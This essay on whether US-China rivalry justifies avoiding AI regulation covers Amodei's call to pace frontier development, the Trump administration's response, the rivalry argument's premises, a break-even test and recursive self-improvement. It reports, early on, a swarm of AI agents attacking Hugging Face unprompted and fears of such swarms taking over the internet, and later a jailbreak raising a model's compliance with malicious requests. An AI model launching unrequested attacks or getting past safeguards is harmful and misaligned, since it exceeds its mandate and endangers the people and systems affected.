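# Whether geopolitical rivalry justifies avoiding AI regulation, and the case for judging AI policy by humanity's long-term interests

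## What the dispute is about

The argument from rivalry is that a state should avoid regulating artificial intelligence (AI) because regulation would let a rival state take the lead. In the United States, the rival is nearly always China. Politicians and companies had used the argument for years before September 2026, when a public exchange between the head of an AI company and the American president made it front-page news.

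On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking his own industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that earlier that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet. The heads of several competing companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, said they agreed with him.

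The next day, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he also allowed for "guardrails" without saying what they might be.

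Trump's reply also included claims that do not depend on rivalry with China. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he said that the people raising the alarm were "bringing up things that won't happen", and a day later, on a telephone call with the head of the chip designer Nvidia, he called the matter "a hoax". On his own social network he added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, in posts that Business Today reproduced in *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*. If the dangers are imaginary or existing powers are enough, new safety rules are unnecessary whatever China does. The argument from rivalry matters only where a danger is real and present law fails to deal with it, because only there would a country be accepting a risk for the sake of staying ahead.

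The two men also agreed that the lead matters. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could buy time for safety work without giving up the American lead. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" and in the same interviews called losing the edge over China a national security threat. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, wanted action to slow development. Superville and Tang noted that neither Johnson nor Jeffries offered concrete steps. So almost everyone in the American debate accepts rivalry as a reason to avoid regulation. They disagree about whether it is sufficient by itself or whether other considerations can outweigh it.

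The think tank Brookings used the popular version of the question as the title of a podcast, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). Whether a slower United States would lose its lead is a question of fact, or at least of forecasting. The title leaves out a question of value, which is whether losing the lead would be worse than the harm that a rule prevents. A person could expect the United States to lose its lead and still judge that loss to be no worse than the harm.

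Some critics attacked Amodei's motives. David Sacks, an investor and co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, suspected "regulatory capture", meaning an established company's use of rules to hold back newer competitors. He also told the companies to slow down without waiting for permission if their unreleased models frightened them. In Beijing, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering and vicious competition would hamper global governance of AI. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state-backed newspaper *Global Times*, directed that criticism at Amodei as well as Washington, because he wanted any slowdown to stay within American companies' lead. From China, both Amodei and the president, who refused to slow down, appeared to support American primacy.

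### The basic terms, and who leads

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A single general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and operate a computer. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Trump says that the United States leads every other country "by a lot", whereas Chen describes American worry about a narrowing lead. Analysts usually state a lead as the number of months a follower needs to match the abilities of the leader's current models.

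Compute is the computing power that developers use to train their models, which learn from enormous amounts of data, and to run them every time somebody uses them. It comes chiefly from advanced chips, and the leading designer of these chips is Nvidia, an American company. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson, reject the idea of an AI race in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), but they grant that until late 2024 much of the American lead rested on access to chips and data and on the capital to train very large models.

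Governments can use that dependence by imposing export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to other countries. But a Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad. When Amodei set out a legislative programme on 30 November 2026, he therefore asked for an end to remote access from China as well as to sales, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

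Export controls are also government rules on the AI industry, and they cost American companies sales. But the argument from rivalry doesn't count against them as it does against domestic safety rules, because they are meant to hold the rival back. Amodei wants both export controls and domestic safety rules. In September 2025 he was already in Washington pressing for export controls and transparency rules, and he complained that some officials talked about the two countries as if they were "two companies fighting for a market", as Semafor reported in *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI's economic impact* (2025).

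### What "regulation" covers

AI regulation covers measures that work in different ways, and geopolitical rivalry is a much more plausible reason to avoid some of them than others. Much of the public debate, however, treats regulation as a single thing that a country has more or less of.

Disclosure duties require developers to publish information. For example, the federal standard that Amodei proposed in June 2025 would have required developers of powerful models to disclose how they test for national security risks and reduce them. Complying mainly takes staff time. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei said that Anthropic already released such information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, so for these companies the standard would mostly have made an existing practice mandatory. An opponent who cites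 rivalry with China has to show either that the paperwork slows research or that the published material helps a competitor.

Testing and audits bring in an outsider to examine the model or the company. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Such a rule causes little delay if a developer may keep working during the test, but if the developer must pass before continuing, the delay lasts as long as the test. A rule that requires testing only before public release lets a company keep using an untested model internally, including for research on the next one. Amodei's November programme would also cover internal training and use.

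Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. Tort law already does this, and Amodei proposes to keep it in force even for companies that comply with new safety rules. Liability imposes no waiting period, so it slows developers only to the extent that the prospect of a lawsuit makes them careful. Sacks told the AI companies that they already faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

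Rules that forbid or restrict particular uses of AI do not limit the underlying technology. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat* lists a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons among Amodei's suggestions. Such a ban would not itself stop anyone from training a stronger general model.

Limits on the pace of development, by contrast, are meant to cause delay. For example, Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios of AI development, defines such limits by when AI above a specified level of capability appears within a given jurisdiction. The appeal to China is a direct objection to this kind of delay, because people measure the lead in time.

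A full halt goes further. The standard example is the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. People often confuse halting with pacing. Amodei distinguishes them, writing that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

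The claim that "regulation would cost us the lead" can't be assessed until the speaker names the rule. The argument could be decisive against a unilateral halt and have almost no force against a duty to publish test results. In politics, people have often used it against AI regulation in general. In 2025, when Republicans in Congress proposed to bar the states from regulating AI for ten years, the head of a technology trade association called the ban "important in the race against China". Arbel and Tokson quote this remark and several like it. The proposed ban made no distinction between states that wanted disclosure and states that wanted to slow research.

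### How rivalry became central to US policy

Almost immediately after taking office in January 2025, Trump rescinded an order by his predecessor, Joe Biden, that required basic safety reporting from AI companies. A few days later he signed his own order on American leadership in AI, directing federal officials to change existing policies that might inhibit development. In February, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned other governments that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He has also linked the issue to China, and Arbel and Tokson quote his concern that if America paused to work on safety, its people could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

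Republicans and Democrats have both argued for staying ahead of China on AI, but they have drawn different lessons from that premise. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, has warned that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. On its own, his warning is a reason to care about the lead, but it doesn't show which rules would endanger it.

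In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", which called for cutting red tape and removing barriers to innovation. The government's page on the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, opens by describing the country as a competitor in a race for "global dominance" in AI. According to the page, the nation with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the standards for the rest of the world and gain broadly in wealth and security. An order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws, and another, of June 2026, was titled "Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the trade-off most frankly. Ordering AI into a range of military systems, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend.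 Hegseth at least admits risks on both sides and says which he considers larger, a judgment that evidence could in principle overturn.

After the exchange of September 2026, the administration took several steps, none of them towards legislation. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced this as the start of an era. On the same day he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) stressed that the accord is voluntary. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*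 (Robles, 2026). In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The accord is hard to reconcile with the broadest form of the argument from rivalry. An audit takes the same amount of engineers' time whether it is voluntary or required by law, so a government that welcomes voluntary audits cannot easily oppose mandatory ones on the ground that they take time. It has to object to compulsion itself, for instance because officials might apply a legal rule clumsily or add to it every year. Even that objection may not be firm, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described the White House as considering whether to turn the accord into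 binding regulation.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans, and the new members take office in January 2027. In *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, Revell (2026) expected more pressure for AI regulation and closer scrutiny of data centres. But Trump keeps his veto, and before the vote he had promised to become "Mr. Veto", adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals" (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). A federal AI law in 2027 or 2028 will therefore almost certainly need his consent, which makes his view of the race with China a practical obstacle for anyone drafting one. Members' positions on AI do not wholly follow party lines. In September Cruz was discussing legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna,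 a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*.

Meanwhile, the administration has continued with the accord. Its AI task force met the six signatories on 3 December and set deadlines, which CNA listed in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline would break its promise to the White House but would not violate any law.

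## The argument from rivalry, premise by premise

Defenders of the argument from rivalry make it mostly in interviews and speeches, and they seldom state the whole of it at once. Their remarks add up to four premises:

1. Leading in AI brings a country large and lasting advantages, and a rival's lead brings it grave harm.
2. Regulation slows AI developers appreciably.
3. The rival would not slow down as well, and would overtake.
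4. The loss from being overtaken outweighs the harm that regulation prevents.

The conclusion is that the state should avoid regulating AI.

### The premises in their defenders' words

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, makes the fullest case for the value of leading in AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic argues that powerful AI could free the Chinese Communist Party from that limit. It also expects AI to shape the military balance, and gives as an example its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the party would have had first access to it and could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

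Anthropic also argues that a lead might last because a company with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods sooner. This effect grows as AI models do more of the research. Anthropic puts the present American lead at several months or more. It believes tighter export controls and action against distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) could together extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. Both measures would also help Anthropic's business, since it competes with Chinese companies.

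But Anthropic thinks the word "race" can mislead, because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" depends on there being such a line. Without one, a country that falls three months behind can try to catch up, although Anthropic's own account of how leads grow implies that catching up gets harder with time.

Members of the administration have described the danger more briefly. In Paris in 2025, Vance accused some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, The American Bazaar reported. Bessent, who manages the administration's dealings with China on AI, said in June 2026 that America's "biggest risk" in the field was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). By September he was saying, "There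 is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and that if China pulled away "nothing else would matter". In *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, Bloomberg interpreted these remarks as aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes, so he may not have had safety rules in mind.

Sacks has been the most specific about how much regulation could set the United States back. In June 2026 he warned against "an FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before anyone may sell it. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported him saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". On his estimate, a three-month approval process would use up between a third and a half of that lead. The delay stays at three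 months if companies may keep working with a new model while officials examine it. If they may not use the model for research until it passes, each approval also delays the start of the next model, and the delays add up.

Sacks also blames public attitudes. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he called the gloomy view of AI a "self-inflicted injury", according to Fortune (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that beat leading American ones in some coding tests. Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models, and added, "This is how you lose the AI race." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) treated the release as support for his position. Kimi K3 is evidence that the American lead was small, which makes each month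 of it more valuable. But the federal scheme for examining new models was still voluntary when Kimi K3 was released, so the release is not evidence that regulation had made the lead small.

Bessent made the claim about China's behaviour when he said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The US and China have since set up a dialogue on AI that covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

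Cruz gave a longer version of the argument in a September interview, which El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* quoted in Spanish. He said the Chinese were setting no safety limits and were about six months behind. If the government shut down the American AI industry, he said, China would catch up in six months and then take a large lead, leaving Americans without the tools to defend themselves.

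Cruz's calculation assumes that China could keep up its speed with no new American models to learn from. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants a pause on the most advanced development, rejects that assumption. According to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he said that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so with a pause "we actually slow China down as well". Bessent disagrees with Casar about the pause but agrees that Chinese developers do this. He told a House committee in September that Chinese models "distill from the US models", which he called a polite way of saying "steal", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Anyone who says that Chinese companies depend on copying American models, but would race ahead without them, needs to explain how both can be true.

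Defenders of the argument usually assume that being overtaken would be worse than the harm a rule prevents, though Hegseth did compare the two risks. Cruz also made a comparison, saying that there would be killer robots and that he preferred American ones to Chinese ones. But he was choosing between two disasters, while a safety rule is meant to prevent disaster. Judging such a rule means weighing a greater chance of a Chinese lead against a smaller chance of an American disaster.

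Sacks supports the same premise by treating the harm as small. He told Fox Business that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe and called the alarm almost a "moral panic". But he said he was open to evidence and admitted that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon".

### What follows from the premises

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If leading brings no great advantage and a rival's lead does no great harm, a country loses little by falling behind. If a rule doesn't slow developers, it doesn't shrink the lead. If China would slow down too, or could not overtake, American developers can slow down and still stay ahead. And if being overtaken would be bad but the harm a rule prevents is worse, the country should accept some risk of being overtaken.

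Rules differ so much in the delay they cause and the harm they prevent that people who appeal to rivalry draw different conclusions from it. The mildest is that rivalry is a reason to regulate carefully. A stronger one is that it is a reason against some rules, such as a moratorium. The strongest is that rivalry alone is enough reason not to regulate AI at all.

Bessent defended careful regulation in May 2026, when American and Chinese officials discussed AI guardrails in Beijing. He wanted "the most innovation and the highest level of safety" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Cruz ended his remarks about killer robots by calling for a balance.

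Anthropic also accepts regulation, and wants more of it than either man. Its May paper recommends no domestic safety rules, only measures on chips, distillation and the export of American AI. But a month later the company proposed letting the government block the release of models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue, according to Axios. The two positions are consistent, because Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race pushes companies to skip safety measures and makes governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. On that view, a large lead is useful partly because it makes regulation easier.

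Sacks opposes requiring approval before release, but he would like a single federal rulebook in place of separate state laws, and he speaks of "addressing risks in a targeted way". In Paris, Vance objected to "excessive regulation", as Dmitracova quotes him in *Excessive regulation could ‘kill’ AI industry, JD Vance tells government leaders*, and someone who holds that view could still support some regulation.

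Johnson's position is harder to determine. On 13 September he objected to regulation in general, saying on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). On NBC the same day, he asked for guardrails and said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he objected to a moratorium, saying it would mean that "we will lose our edge to China".

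In those later remarks, reported in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), Johnson added that companies should slow down if they wanted to. A voluntary slowdown reduces the lead as much as a compulsory one, so his remaining objection is to compulsion. He also told CNN that Congress was less qualified than the developers to understand the technology, a claim that doesn't depend on China having AI companies.

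None of these defenders says outright that rivalry alone rules out every kind of regulation, but Trump comes closest. On 14 September he rejected further federal regulation and said that restrictions would benefit China. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, took a similar position soon afterwards, according to MeriTalk. Trump also dismisses the danger itself and, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), views the industry as an engine of the stock market. These other grounds do not prove that he considers rivalry insufficient, since people often give several reasons when they think one would be enough.

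### Abiri's reconstruction

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at the Peking University School of Transnational Law, described the argument with different premises before most of these statements, and called it the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). In his version, every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any possible reduction in risk from early oversight. States should therefore postpone or dilute regulation until they have an unassailable lead, an approach he summarizes as "win first, tidy up later".

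Abiri says the argument needs three assumptions. The "durable lead" assumption is that a burst of speed from deregulation can produce a long-lasting gap between countries. The "low drag" assumption, despite its name, is that rules slow developers enough that removing them would bring a real gain in speed. The "net strategic benefit" assumption, which he also calls "net security benefit", is that reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty and lightly governed deployment takes away. Abiri thinks all three are false. He cites, among other things, the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models and evidence that well-designed rules can help innovation.

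Abiri's low-drag assumption is the same as the premise that regulation slows developers. His assumption of net strategic benefit corresponds to the premise about the balance of harms, except that he counts only effects on national security. He makes no separate assumption about what the rival would do. This omission matters because someone could grant all three of his assumptions and still reject the conclusion if they think China would agree to slow down too.

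Abiri demands a more durable lead than a defender of the argument needs. A one-year lead might be enough if that year was decisive, and Abiri concedes that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or set dominant standards. Cruz and Bessent talk less about the benefits of a long American lead than about the danger of a Chinese one. If leads are short, China's would be too, which would weaken their case, but they could reply that a hostile government can do great damage in a few months.

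Abiri argues against the strongest conclusion, that speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk. Refuting that claim still leaves Sacks free to argue that speed is worth more than the reduction from one particular approval process. Abiri is right, though, to draw attention to the promise of regulation later. The defenders do not say how large a lead would be enough to start regulating, and if the contest has no finish line, as Anthropic maintains, "win first" sets no date for regulation to begin.

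Both sides can also use this reasoning. Abiri finds a similar but narrower tendency in Beijing, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI kept strict content controls but dropped the draft's general licensing requirement.

### A break-even test

The simple arithmetic below uses invented numbers to show what the premise about the balance of harms requires.

Suppose that a rule cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4% and raises the chance that the rival leads from 20% to 23%. The increase is three times as large as the reduction, so the rule is worth having if the rival's lead would be less than a third as bad as the catastrophe.

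For example, if catastrophe has a badness of 100 and a rival's lead has a badness of 20, the rule lowers the expected loss from 9.0 to 8.6, so it is worth having. If a rival's lead has a badness of 40 instead, the rule raises the expected loss from 13.0 to 13.2, and the country is better off without it.

The break-even point for any rule is the fall in the chance of catastrophe divided by the rise in the chance that the rival leads. It varies greatly between rules:

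| Rule (all numbers invented) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the rival leads | Worth having unless a rival's lead is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish test results | 5% to 4.8% | 20% to 20.1% | more than twice as bad as catastrophe |
| Approval before release | 5% to 4% | 20% to 23% | more than a third as bad |
| Unilateral halt | 5% to 3% | 20% to 60% | more than a twentieth as bad |

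On these numbers, someone who considers a Chinese lead exactly as bad as catastrophe should oppose the halt and the approval process but support the duty to publish. To rule out all regulation, a defender of the argument from rivalry would have to show that every possible rule fails the test. If Bessent's "nothing else would matter" were literally true, any rule that raised the chance of a Chinese lead at all would fail, and so would the voluntary slowdowns that Johnson and Sacks are willing to let companies choose.

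The test leaves out how safely the rival would build AI. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are mostly about misuse by people and are weaker evidence about whether developers would lose control of an AI system. But if Chinese developers are less careful, a rule that makes a Chinese lead more likely also increases the risk of catastrophe.

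More invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 4% if American companies lead and 9% if Chinese companies do. With an 80% chance of an American lead, the overall chance of catastrophe is 5%, as before. Now suppose that a rule cuts the American figure to 2.5% without changing the Chinese figure. If the rule had no effect on who leads, the overall chance would fall to 3.8%. But the rule also raises the chance of a Chinese lead from 20% to 23%, so the overall chance falls only to 4.0%. That shift cancels about a sixth of the gain in safety. To cancel all of it, with the other numbers unchanged, the chance of catastrophe under a Chinese lead would have to be above 42%.

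A lead is also a matter of degree, but the test treats the rival as either leading or not. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind American ones, yet China gains the advantage by putting AI to use faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. A rule might also change the rival's behaviour. Casar believes American guardrails would show China that the United States was serious about a treaty. If he is right, a rule could make a Chinese lead less likely.

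Finally, the test applies to each rule separately, but governments can combine policies, as Amodei proposes to do with safety rules and export controls. If the controls slowed Chinese companies as much as the rules slowed American ones, the chance of a Chinese lead would stay at 20%, and the package would pass the test easily. A critic could reply that the United States would have a longer lead if it adopted the controls without the safety rules. That is the right comparison for a government that intends to tighten the controls anyway, and such a government still has to decide whether the extra safety is worth a shorter lead.

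## Whether a lead in AI lasts and what it brings

The first premise of the argument from rivalry concerns the value of leading in AI. A lead could mean better models, wider use of AI across the economy, military advantage, or the power to set standards, though defenders of the premise usually speak of it as a single thing. A country can also lead in cyber defence, robotics, the training of engineers and much else, and Bauschard points out in *The Race to What?* (2026) that these advantages need not all belong to the same country.

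### Four kinds of lead

When analysts state a lead in months, they mean a lead in models. Anthropic considers this the most important kind of lead because it expects better models to change the military balance and attract customers at home and abroad.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that wide adoption matters more than invention. In his historical work, he finds that the countries that gained most from general-purpose technologies such as electricity were those that spread them through many industries, which took large numbers of ordinary engineers. On that view, the United States could have the world's best model for ten years and still lose ground to a country that made better use of slightly worse ones. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races with China, and they also treat bringing AI into the economy as a separate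 race from innovation.

Some military advantages depend on AI models much more than others. Anthropic says that if a model gains a new ability to find software weaknesses, a government could use it within weeks. Drones take longer because, as Bauschard points out, somebody has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the units, and a higher test score for a model doesn't replace any of that work. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese army already buys DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, so an army can benefit from AI without having the world's best models.

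The power to set standards seems to depend more on sales than on quality. In Anthropic's worse scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba fill data centres in poorer countries with older chips and second-tier models. Beijing gains influence over those markets in this scenario because the product is cheap and good enough.

A rule that slows the training of new models directly affects only the lead in models. Hospitals, factories and armies can keep installing the models that already exist. So someone who opposes such a rule because China might win the wider economic contest has to explain how a few months' delay in new models would decide that contest.

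### Why a lead in models may be short

Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI models is hard to keep and brings less than its advocates expect. Like Anthropic, they see no finish line in AI comparable to the first Moon landing in the space race. A country that develops a better weapon usually has an advantage only until others copy it. To make the advantage permanent, it would have to disable its competitor by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or threatening to annihilate it. Arbel and Tokson think any politician who wants this should say so openly, because people don't normally take winning a race to mean a war of domination.

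A lead can still be valuable even though the race has no finish line. A company in a competitive market never wins for good, but it earns more in the years when it is ahead. A country therefore has to keep renewing its lead, which is harder the faster others catch up.

Arbel and Tokson think rivals catch up quickly, because knowledge about AI leaks. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Meta released its Llama models openly, and DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on them. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

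Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. It was OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that this approach would bring new abilities, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether it would work on a large scale. Although OpenAI said little about its methods, the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and they shifted their efforts to it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach successfully.

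The four months in this example are the time between the two releases. OpenAI had a working model before the public saw it, so DeepSeek was more than four months behind. The leak also depended on the release, so a company that kept its best model private and used it only for research would give competitors no such clue.

Rivals could still steal the technology. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes that hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google. Arbel and Tokson add that a model in a company's networked data centre is easier to steal than nuclear secrets in a classified government building.

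Arbel and Tokson also give two counterexamples to their own claim. Leaders in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips, and in stealth aircraft have stayed ahead for decades. They explain that these leads rest on factories, enormous investment and practical know-how that nobody can write down, whereas advances in AI spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers.

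That explanation fits the software, but AI also needs chips, and the most advanced chips need EUV machines. Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter export controls, cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If those figures are roughly right, the United States has a short lead in methods and a much more durable one in compute. Arbel and Tokson largely accept this, since they say a sustainable lead may come from chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation. A duty to publish test results does not weaken any of these.

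Arbel and Tokson's economic argument is that AI has few network effects. A telephone network or a social media site becomes more useful to each customer as others join, which protects the first company to enter the market. They find that AI customers instead treat models as interchangeable and switch when a cheaper or better one appears, though they admit that there are strong arguments on both sides. Lock-in seems more likely for data centres than for models, since a government that has just paid for a data centre will not replace it soon.

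The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion from history in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, which he wrote before GPT-5 existed. Thomas Edison may have "won" electricity and Henry Ford the car, and both grew rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change. All developed countries now have both technologies. Alexander thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. He argues that AI is more like stealth bombers, because a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI rather than none.

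His examples are somewhat selective. Industrial Britain used steam-powered gunboats against China in the war of 1839 to 1842, and China needed far more than two years to catch up. An ordinary technology can let one country coerce another if the gap is wide enough and lasts. Alexander does make an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself. He writes that Americans could then go to bed with China six months ahead and wake up to find that it had fusion power and starships.

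### How self-improvement could widen a small lead

Recursive self-improvement is the strongest reason to think that a lead of a few months could become decisive. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it would widen the gap in ability between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

When progress speeds up, the same lead in months becomes a much larger lead in capability. Suppose, for illustration, that a follower is always six months behind. If the leader's capability doubles every year, the follower has about 70% of it. If AI researchers speed up progress until capability doubles every month, the follower has less than 2%. If the leader also has more compute, the follower may fall further behind in months as well.

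Whether progress speeds up like this depends on a contest between two effects. Better AI does more research, but research gets harder as people and machines use up the easier ideas. Economists often describe the result with an equation for the growth of A, the efficiency of AI software:

dA/dt = k × A^r

The left side is the rate of improvement, and k is a constant. As the software improves, its percentage growth rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1 (exponential growth), and rises if r is above 1.

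In a version that Ord takes from earlier work, AI does all the research, the amount of compute is fixed, and r = 1 + λ − β. Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, given that they duplicate some of each other's work, and β (beta) measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so progress accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar balance with a "reproduction number", the term epidemiologists use for the spread of an infection. Its threshold depends on that balance, and an AI system can cross it without reaching any particular level of intelligence.

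The best available estimate suggests that, by September 2026, AI had not reached the point where it could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for AI to reach that threshold. From the reported productivity gains of AI engineers, they estimated that each point had added about 9% since coding agents arrived.

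That gap offers little reassurance, because Cunningham and colleagues call the uncertainty in their data and model vast and think the return has been rising lately. Ord adds that past returns cannot show whether a process will explode later. Below the threshold, AI still speeds up research, but the acceleration continues only if the supply of chips or people keeps growing.

Sceptics expect bottlenecks to limit AI progress. Arbel and Tokson say that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that the final limits will be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues list other possible bottlenecks, including high-quality data and researchers' "taste", their sense of which ideas are worth trying. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the steps towards a new insight have to happen one after another, so running more AI agents in parallel doesn't produce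 it sooner. But an AI that thought a hundred times faster than a person could still do a person's year of such steps in a few days.

Ord doubts the most extreme forecasts, in which AI capability rises towards infinity, because every round of improvement takes time. Finding a new way to arrange an AI agent's tools may take seconds, but developing a better method of training a base model takes months, and developing a successor to EUV lithography takes decades. He finds it plausible that AI research would speed up to a very fast but steady exponential pace and later level off.

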